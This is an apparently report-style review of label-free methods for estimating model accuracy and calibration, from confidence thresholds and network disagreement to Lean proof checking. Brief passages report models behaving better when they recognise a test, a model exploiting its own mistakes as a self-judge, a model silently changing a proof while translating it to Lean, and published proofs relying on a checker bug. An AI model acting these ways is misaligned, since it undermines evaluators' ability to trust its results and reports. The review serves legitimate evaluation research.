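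Garg and colleagues also analyse a simplified case that helps to explain when the method works. Suppose a classifier tells cows from camels partly by their shape and partly by the background, since most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. In the original photographs, 10% have the "wrong" background, and the classifier gets half of these wrong and all the others right. Its error rate is 5%, so the method sets the threshold to put 5% of the photographs below it. If low confidence occurs only with wrong backgrounds, all the photographs below the threshold have wrong backgrounds. In a new collection where 60% of the backgrounds are wrong, the error rate is 30%, and 30% of the photographs fall below the threshold. The estimate is exactly right, even though accuracy has dropped by 25 points.

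The estimate is wrong if the animals themselves also become harder to recognise. If the classifier now misclassifies 80% of the wrong-background photographs but is as confident as before, the true error rate is 48% while the estimate is still 30%.

### Confidence and variety

A model can be confident about every input because it has started giving the same answer to all of them. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, therefore compared 12 label-free scores, including some that also measure how evenly the predictions cover the classes. Scores that combined confidence and variety generally followed true accuracy most closely. The best was the nuclear norm, calculated from a matrix P with a row of class probabilities for each of n inputs and a column for each of k classes:

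score = (sum of the singular values of P) / √(min(n, k) × n)

For 100 inputs and two classes, the score is 1 if the model always gives one class 100% probability and chooses each class 50 times. It is 0.71 if the model gives the same class 100% every time, and 0.5 if it gives each class 50% every time.

This score is higher when predictions are more varied, which is a good sign only if the classes are fairly balanced. If 99 of 100 patients are healthy, a perfect and fully confident model scores 0.77, not much more than a model that calls everyone healthy. Deng and colleagues report that scores of this type still work under moderate imbalance but may fail when it is severe. Converting the score into an accuracy also takes labelled data from several settings, because a score of 0.77 does not mean 77% accuracy.

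### Disagreement between networks

Another approach uses a second network. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same images, changing only random details such as the starting weights. They counted how often the two networks gave different answers to new, unlabelled images. Networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images from different starting weights disagreed on 30.7% of the test images, close to their average error rate of 33.7%.

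These numbers didn't have to be so close. Two networks that are each wrong 33.7% of the time could make the same mistakes and never disagree, or make mistakes on entirely different images and disagree 67.4% of the time. Jiang and colleagues prove that the disagreement rate and the error rate are equal on average if the whole population of networks that training could produce is calibrated. Calibrated here means, for example, that among the inputs where 70% of the networks choose some class, that class is correct 70% of the time.

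The proof is short for two classes, 0 and 1. Take all the inputs for which a share q of the networks answers 0. Two randomly chosen networks disagree if one answers 0 and the other 1, which has probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

If the population is calibrated, the correct answer is 0 for a share q of these inputs, and a randomly chosen network gets each of them wrong with probability 1 − q. For the remaining share, 1 − q, the network is wrong with probability q. The error rate is therefore also q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q. This holds for every value of q, so it holds overall.

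Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that this reasoning is circular. The disagreement rate is the error rate that the networks would have if their collective probabilities were correct. Suppose that for some type of input, class A is correct 70% of the time and class B the other 30%, but only 20% of the networks choose A and the rest choose B. The accuracy of a random network is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, or 38%. Two networks agree with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, so the method predicts an accuracy of 68%. Finding the mistake requires checking calibration on the new inputs, and anyone with the labels to do that could measure accuracy directly.

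Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but suggest that calibration can perhaps be assumed when the new inputs come from the original source. Kirsch and Gal tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration was worse on images from a partly different source. It was also worse on inputs where the networks disagreed more, even within the original source, and an estimate matters most for these inputs.

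The method works better in practice than the objection might suggest. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four styles of picture (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks first trained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched the error rate for all but three combinations of styles. But Garg and colleagues found that estimates based on disagreement were off by an average of more than 20 points on new subgroups of living things and 18 points on product reviews from new customers. On the reviews, thresholded confidence was off by less than 2 points.

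The rate at which two networks disagree sets a lower bound on their average error rate, without any assumption about calibration. If each question has a single correct answer and the networks give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30% of the new inputs, their average error rate must therefore be at least 15%. A low disagreement rate doesn't guarantee a low error rate, because both networks may be wrong in the same way.

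### Agreement-on-the-line

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses disagreement without assuming that it equals the error rate. It builds on John Miller and colleagues' finding that when many models' accuracy in a new setting is plotted against their accuracy in the original one, the points often lie close to a straight line. The points fit a line best after a probit transformation, Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A developer could use this line to estimate another model's accuracy in the new setting, but fitting it requires labels from that setting.

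Baek and colleagues plotted agreement between pairs of networks in the same way, which needs no new labels. When the accuracies lay on a line, so did the agreements, and the two lines were nearly the same. When the accuracies were scattered, so were the agreements. Their basic method has four steps:

1. Collect several networks and measure their accuracy on labelled examples from the original setting.
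2. For each pair, measure how often the two agree in the original setting and in the new one.
3. Fit a line, Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(original agreement) + b.
4. Put each network's original accuracy into the same equation to estimate its new accuracy.

For a replication of the CIFAR-10 test set, the agreement line had slope a = 0.857 and intercept b = −0.205. A network with 95% accuracy on the original images has Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645, which the line maps to 1.205, an estimated accuracy of 88.6%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%. For another replication the lines were further apart, and the same calculation gives 87.6% with the agreement line and 83.6% with the line fitted to the true accuracies.

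A refined version of the method, which also uses each network's own agreement with the others, had an average error of less than 2.1 points on seven of the eight data sets where the lines were straight. On the other two, it was off by about 5 points. The developer can see from the unlabelled data whether the agreements form a line, and distrust the estimate if they don't. However, this check relies on a regularity that researchers have observed but not explained. The regularity doesn't hold for random forests or other classical models, whose agreements can form a line that differs from the line for accuracy. Changing the correct answers for the new inputs would also leave all the agreements unchanged.

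Most developers now adapt a large pre-trained model instead of training a network from scratch, which makes their models more alike. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways of making adapted copies of one model differ: starting the final layer from random weights, changing the order of the training examples, and training on different subsets of them. Only random final layers reliably produced the line needed to estimate accuracy. The other copies still agreed with each other on new kinds of input as their accuracy fell, so the method overestimated their accuracy. On corrupted images, the average estimation error was 15% of the true accuracy with random final layers and 36% to 37% with the other two approaches.

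### Reference models from outside

A model from another developer may have different weaknesses, which should make it a better check. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of captioned images. The method rescales CLIP's confidence to match that of the model under test, then averages the two models' predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one. This average stands in for the correct answers. Finally, the method again applies a threshold chosen on labelled data from the original setting.

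Across 18 sets of images, the average error was 6.53 points, compared with 6.72 for the best earlier method, which uses only the model's own predictions. The outside model, CLIP, therefore added little on average. Replacing it with a similar model, SigLIP, raised the error to 7.32, a larger change than the improvement over the earlier method. The improvement may be small partly because the method takes its scale of confidence from the model under test, which tends to be overconfident in new settings.

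An outside model can be more useful for finding individual errors. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have one language model read another's answer and measure how surprising it finds the words. The measure is perplexity:

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | the question and the earlier tokens)),

where p is the second model's probability for each of the answer's T tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that it gave them a typical probability of 5%. On MMLU, this surprise had an average AUROC of 0.73 for identifying wrong answers, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. It was less reliable on trivia. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Llama-3-8B's answers to questions with a supporting passage, its surprise had an AUROC of 0.77, while Llama's own uncertainty reached 0.89.

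Surprise can therefore help to rank answers without labels, but it doesn't show what share of them are wrong. Estimating that share from agreement with another model is unreliable if the models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If two models failed on the same 20% of questions and chose the same wrong option that often, they would agree on 97% of all questions, although each was right on only 80%. In that study, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions.

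The problem also seems to persist as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models and cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

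### Entropy traces

The entropy of a language model's next-token predictions measures its uncertainty at each token. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, summarise the entropy values across an answer with a few statistics, such as their average, maximum and spread. They train a small classifier on graded answers to predict from these statistics whether an answer is correct. Averaging the classifier's predictions over a new set of questions estimates the model's accuracy on that set.

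The tests covered nine models with between 3 and 20 billion parameters and ten sets of science and mathematics questions. When the classifier was trained on one easy set and one very hard set, its estimates for the other eight were off by 3 to 15 points on average, depending on the model. Training on two sets of medium difficulty gave errors of 9 to 19 points. With only one training set, the typical error was 20 points or more for every model. The choice of labelled questions therefore had a large effect on the error, probably because a classifier that has seen both easy and hard questions can place new ones between them.

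A much simpler method, thresholding the highest entropy anywhere in the reply, did at least as well. Its typical error across all the choices of training questions was 8 points, compared with 13 for the classifier. The classifier can also predict graded scores, which a threshold on right and wrong answers can't do. When Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained it on another language model's ratings of conversations, its predictions followed the ratings closely on new topics for only four of the nine models.

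These estimates can be accurate for a whole set of questions even when the predictions for individual answers barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If those predictions are noisy but correct on average, the noise cancels over a large set. A developer could use such an estimate to find topics where a model is weak, but not to decide which answers to accept.

### Changes that the inputs don't reveal

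The difficult cases are those where something relevant has changed but has left no trace in what the model sees. For example, the people who write or rate a text may belong to a different group. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that ordinary corrections for a shift ignore such changes and can therefore be too optimistic. They propose adding an allowance for them. The allowance for the estimated loss is at most

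ρ × C₁ × C₂ × σ × ν.

The available data determine σ, which measures how badly the visible information predicts the loss, and ν, which grows as the visible inputs become less like the original ones. The other three terms describe how much the hidden variables affect the loss (C₁), how much they differ between the two settings (C₂), and how closely these two effects coincide (ρ). Suppose the estimated error rate is 20%, σ = 0.4 and ν = 1.5. If the product of the other three terms is 0.1, the true error rate could be as high as 26%. If the product is 0.5, it could be as high as 50%.

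The data can't determine that product, so the developer has to choose a plausible value. Lin and colleagues suggest comparing the hidden variables with visible ones whose effect is known. The developer can use this to find out how strong a hidden change would have to be to make the model unacceptable, but not to rule out that such a change has happened.

The available information may also have become less reliable. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* considers the common case where the population changes and errors enter the data at the same time. Most earlier methods were designed for one kind of change.

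A few labels can answer questions that no amount of unlabelled data can. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example where the inputs stay the same but a fixed share of the correct answers changes at random. No check on the inputs can reveal this, yet a sample of 100 labels is enough to estimate the new error rate to within about 10 percentage points. More detailed guarantees require more labels. Conformal prediction relies on new cases being exchangeable with the reserved ones, and *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) works out how many new labels can replace that assumption when the guarantee must hold within every class. For K classes and a tolerance of ε, the number grows in proportion to K log K / ε². Going from 10 classes to 100 therefore takes about 20 times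 as many labels, and halving the tolerance takes four times as many.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A more modest aim is to detect when an input is unlike the training data and refer it to a person. The standard detectors flag an input when the model has low confidence, when several networks disagree, or when the network's internal activity is far from anything it produced in training. They can catch a hand X-ray sent to a model built for chest X-rays, or a photograph of an animal outside the known classes.

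Low confidence is an unreliable sign that an input is unlike the training data, because a classifier has to divide its probability among the classes it was trained on, and ordinary training doesn't make it divide that probability evenly when an input is unfamiliar. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a tumour is malignant from its diameter in centimetres, x, using the logit 2(x − 3), and was trained on diameters from 1 to 5 cm. For a tumour of 2.5 cm, it gives a probability of 27%. If someone enters the same diameter in millimetres, x is 25, which is far outside the training range, but the logit is 44 and the model is more confident than it was on any tumour in its training data, giving a probability of almost 100%.

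Many neural networks can become very confident on inputs far from their training data. If a network's units output zero for negative inputs and respond in proportion to positive ones, the network is made of linear pieces. A straight line leading away from the training data eventually enters a last piece, where each class's score changes at a constant rate. Unless the scores of the leading classes change at the same rate, the gap between them grows without limit and the network's confidence approaches 100%. Pixel values have a maximum, so real images can't go infinitely far in any direction, but distance from the training data doesn't by itself ensure that such a network has low confidence.

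Detectors that measure distance or rarity directly avoid this fault, but no detector can catch every possible kind of unfamiliar input. A detector that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, for example, will miss any new kind that falls entirely within the range it accepts. A system can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs if they overlap little with familiar ones, and if the developer has examples of them or knows roughly where they will lie. For instance, if they always fall where training examples are very rare, the system can learn which regions to reject from enough training data.

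When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, a change in the whole population can be obvious even if single unfamiliar cases are hard to detect. In the first example, normal and abnormal results occur at both the hospital and the clinic, so the best possible detector with a 5% false alarm rate at the hospital would flag only 7% of the clinic's patients. But the change would be clear from 1,000 results, since about 650 would be normal at the hospital, give or take 15, compared with 500 at the clinic.

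This alarm still wouldn't show whether the classifier's accuracy had risen to 77.5% or fallen to 66%. Inputs can look very different without becoming harder, and the alarm won't go off if the correct answers change, for example after a tax rule is amended.

### When equally good models differ in use

Even if a developer knows exactly how the inputs will change, the training data may not determine how a model will respond. Suppose every cow in the training and held-out photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A model that classifies by the animal and a model that classifies by the ground both get all of these photographs right. In a new collection with random backgrounds, the first is right every time and the second half the time. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the data don't determine which of several very different models training will produce.

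More data from the same source wouldn't help, because both models would get those photographs right too. Training also may not find the model that uses the reliable feature. Garg and colleagues describe a simple mathematical case where a linear classifier could rely entirely on a feature that always predicts the label, but training on a finite sample typically makes it use an unreliable one as well.

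The same problem occurs with images of lymph-node tissue from different hospitals. Baek and colleagues compared at least 150 networks on these images. Accuracy at the original hospitals explained only about 26% of the variation in accuracy at the new one, so networks that did equally well at the original hospitals could differ greatly at the new one. For satellite images and several replications of standard test sets, by contrast, the original accuracy explained more than 99% of the variation, and the model that did better on the original test nearly always did better in the new setting too.

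Unlabelled inputs from the new setting can reveal underspecification if the developer has trained several models. The two models in the cow example disagree on half of the new photographs, so their average error rate must be at least 25%. The disagreement doesn't show which model bases its answers on the animals. To find out, the developer could get labels for a few photographs on which the models disagree, or inspect which features each model uses and apply outside knowledge that the ground doesn't determine the species.

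A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test is an extreme case of the same problem, because it gets the same test results as a model that always behaves well. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that newer Claude models launched fewer attacks in a replayed cybersecurity test, but also said more often that they were being tested. This makes their better results weaker evidence of how they would behave in real use.

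## Checking answers by computation

Some questions have answers that follow from fixed rules, so a computer can check an answer without anyone collecting data. The rules of chess determine whether a position is checkmate, and running a program shows what it prints. The two-worlds argument doesn't apply, because a given program prints the same thing in every world. A checker that applies the rules therefore supplies labels that don't depend on how the model rates its own answer.

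Checkers are most useful when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target, for example 4, 6, 25 and 50 to reach 200. Finding 50 × 6 − 25 × 4 takes some trial and error, but checking it takes one line of arithmetic. As He and colleagues point out, such a checker also does not become less reliable as the model's answers become more sophisticated.

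### Mathematics that others can check

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the AI model Fable. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials. It says that if a map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches volume near each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then the map is reversible. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces the post, in which (x, y, z) goes to

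((1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z).

Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports a map whose Jacobian determinant is always −2. But the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it isn't reversible. Anyone with a calculator can confirm this without trusting the model.

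Longer arguments need a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by the rules of logic. Mathematicians mostly use one called Lean (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Writing proofs in this form used to be very slow. For example, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres took about 20 years of work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

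A proof that passed a check in Lean in November 2026 settled the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture is about polytopes, which are shapes like polygons and cubes in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the number of edges needed to connect its two most distant corners. A cube has three dimensions, six sides and a diameter of 3. The conjecture says that the diameter of every polytope is at most some fixed polynomial in its number of dimensions and sides (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof.

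In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts accepted the result without looking at the proof: "I see they have a Lean certificate so I believe the claim." Nobody could check this counterexample by writing it out, because the smallest polytope in the construction has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, a figure Huiberts got from an AI model.

OpenAI treats its model's unchecked proofs as less reliable than the checked ones, warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

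### Measuring calibration with a checker

With a checker, a model could measure its own calibration as follows:

1. Generate many problems that the checker can decide.
2. Answer each one and state a confidence.
3. Run the checker on every answer.
4. Group the answers by confidence and compare each group's confidence with the share that passed.

Suppose the model gives 4,000 answers with 90% confidence and 3,200 of them pass. The model is overconfident by 10 points on these problems, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points, and it can adjust its later confidence to match. Large samples are also practical. At one second per check, a single computer would take 28 hours to produce the 100,000 labels that a precise estimate of the expected calibration error (ECE) can require.

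However, a proof checker only tests whether a proof is valid, and a statement may be true even if the model's proof of it fails. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to each of 1,000 conjectures, then proves 300 and disproves 100. Then 75% of the settled conjectures are true, but the share among all 1,000 could be from 30% to 90%. The model can measure how often its proofs are valid, but it can't measure how often its conjectures are true unless it settles nearly all of them.

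### Training on checked answers

Labels from checking can also serve as rewards. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown with two base models, using 4,000 puzzles for training and 1,000 for evaluation. Each model proposed a solution, then reread it and judged whether it was correct, and this judgment was the reward. Both models ended up more accurate with this reward than with a certainty reward, the kind that had led to collapse in the earlier experiments.

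The model judged its own answers here, so the labels were not independent of it. Around step 200, its verdicts became less accurate as it began to exploit its own mistakes as a judge. They then recovered and agreed with an exact scoring program more than half the time, while the true success rate kept rising. Agreement above 50% is a low standard. The smaller base model, Qwen3-1.7B, also learned with only one of two wordings of the request for a verdict. Its instruction-tuned version learned with both, improving from just over 60% accuracy to over 80%. The experiment suggests that a model's judgement is more useful when judging is easy, but the exact program was needed to tell when the verdicts could be trusted.

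*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has the model write its own tasks and uses Python to check the answers. The model writes a short Python program and an input, and running the program gives the output. The model then has to work out the output from the program and input, the input from the program and output, or the program from several examples of inputs and outputs. The correct answer depends on what the program does, so a mistaken belief of the model's can't become the label.

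This training raised the average mathematics scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 points, although all the training tasks were about code. Zhao and colleagues describe the method as using no external data. This is true of the tasks, but the models had already learned from human text, and the developers supplied the Python interpreter.

The gains are in accuracy, but the same labels could also test the model's stated confidence. That test would need care because the method rewards the model for writing tasks that it solves only sometimes. The reward is 1 minus its success rate, or zero if it always succeeds or always fails. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of solving every task, says so, and attempts each one eight times. If it keeps only the tasks with one or two successes, its success rate in those attempts is 22%, and it appears overconfident by 28 points. Fresh attempts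 at the same tasks would correct this error, but would not make the tasks more like the ones users bring.

A chess program can test its forecasts of winning by playing against a copy of itself, because the rules decide every result. Its forecasts may still be wrong against other opponents.

### When the model writes the tests

In ordinary programming, running a program shows whether it does what someone wanted only if the expected results are known. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) had a model write programming problems with five tests each, then rewarded it for the share of tests its solutions passed. Accuracy on 123 competition problems rose from 32.0% to 39.1%, or about nine more problems.

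These labels are only partly independent of the model, because the model also wrote the expected results. If it calculates the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 3 instead of 2.5, it may write a test that rejects a correct program and accepts a wrong one. Chen and colleagues recognise this risk in arithmetic, where the model's own solution is no more trustworthy than the answer being checked. They therefore use a majority vote as the answer key, but this has the weaknesses of any agreement reward.

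Tests also cover only some inputs. A program that fails on 20% of inputs will pass five randomly chosen tests 33% of the time, and one that fails on 1% will pass them 95% of the time. A model's own tests may catch fewer errors than random ones, since a model that writes a program without handling empty lists may also leave them out of its tests.

Formal verification closes this gap by proving that a program meets its specification for every permitted input. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) used it to train a model on problems that the model had generated in the programming language Rust. The paper reports that the model improved steadily as the number of problems and training rounds grew, and that the problems had to be varied and suited to the model's ability.

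### Whether the specification says what was meant

A proof checker can correctly verify a proof of a formal statement that doesn't express the intended question. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks on 13 versions of five sets of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. Many may be harmless, and some problems appear in several versions, but a computer could confirm the fault for 398 warnings, for instance with a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

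Some faults come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3. A statement that looks right can therefore mean something else. In one problem, the conditions contradicted each other, which made any conclusion provable. Such faults can raise or lower a model's score, and they distort measured calibration as errors in any other answer key do.

The checking software can also have faults. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, one command could report success without a properly checked proof, and at least three published solutions by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this fault. Training makes such faults more serious, because it rewards whatever the checker accepts.

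Tao's post *Palomar* (2026), which announces a registry of Lean-checked mathematics, lists three things a reader has to establish: that the proof passes, that nobody has added extra axioms, and that the formal statement matches the claim in ordinary language. Software can check the first two, but the third depends on what the claim was meant to say, and that information comes from outside the checker.

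Even when the formal statement matches the original, passing the check may be little evidence that the written argument is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a faulty proof into Lean. The proof was meant to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but it wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the expression is 1, while this product is −1. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without reporting the change, and Lean accepted the result.

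Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One estimate requires control of four extra derivatives in the written version and five in the Lean version. The researchers don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that Lean has established the theorem. But Lean's results can't serve as labels for estimating how often a model's written arguments are sound, because Lean never checked those arguments.

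### From checkable questions to other questions

Most questions that people ask a language model cannot be checked by computation. A model's calibration on mathematics is evidence about its calibration on tax law only if its confidence is about equally reliable in both. Checking mathematical answers cannot establish this, because the results would be the same even if legislators rewrote every tax rule. Researchers need ordinary answer keys to test whether calibration carries over from one subject to the other.

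Results on transfer are mixed, and it can fail even between two subjects whose answers can be checked. Fan and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with RLCR, and it was poorly calibrated on code.

Wang and colleagues examined whether a model is more confident on sets of questions where it is more accurate. For one training method, starting from their specially prepared model raised the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy from 0.619 to 0.976 across sets of mathematics problems, but only from 0.548 to 0.643 across sets of general reasoning questions.

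*CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. At both 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, these models had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) on difficult science questions and trivia than the best method that states confidence only once. This conclusion excludes SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, which the paper treats as a more extreme change from the training subject. Calibration outside that subject remains difficult, according to the paper.

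Random sampling is a related skill that transfers more easily. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained 12 models to sample from specified mathematical distributions, and the models also became better at making varied random choices in ordinary language. But a model can learn to say "heads" 30% of the time without learning anything about which of its factual answers are correct.

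Reading confidence from a model's internal activity has not solved the problem either. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained predictors on this activity to estimate how confident the model would be after answering a question, before it had begun to answer. The predictors carried over between data sets that required similar reasoning. The improvements in calibration were inconsistent between factual recall, logic and mathematics, and depended on the model and the amount of labelled data.
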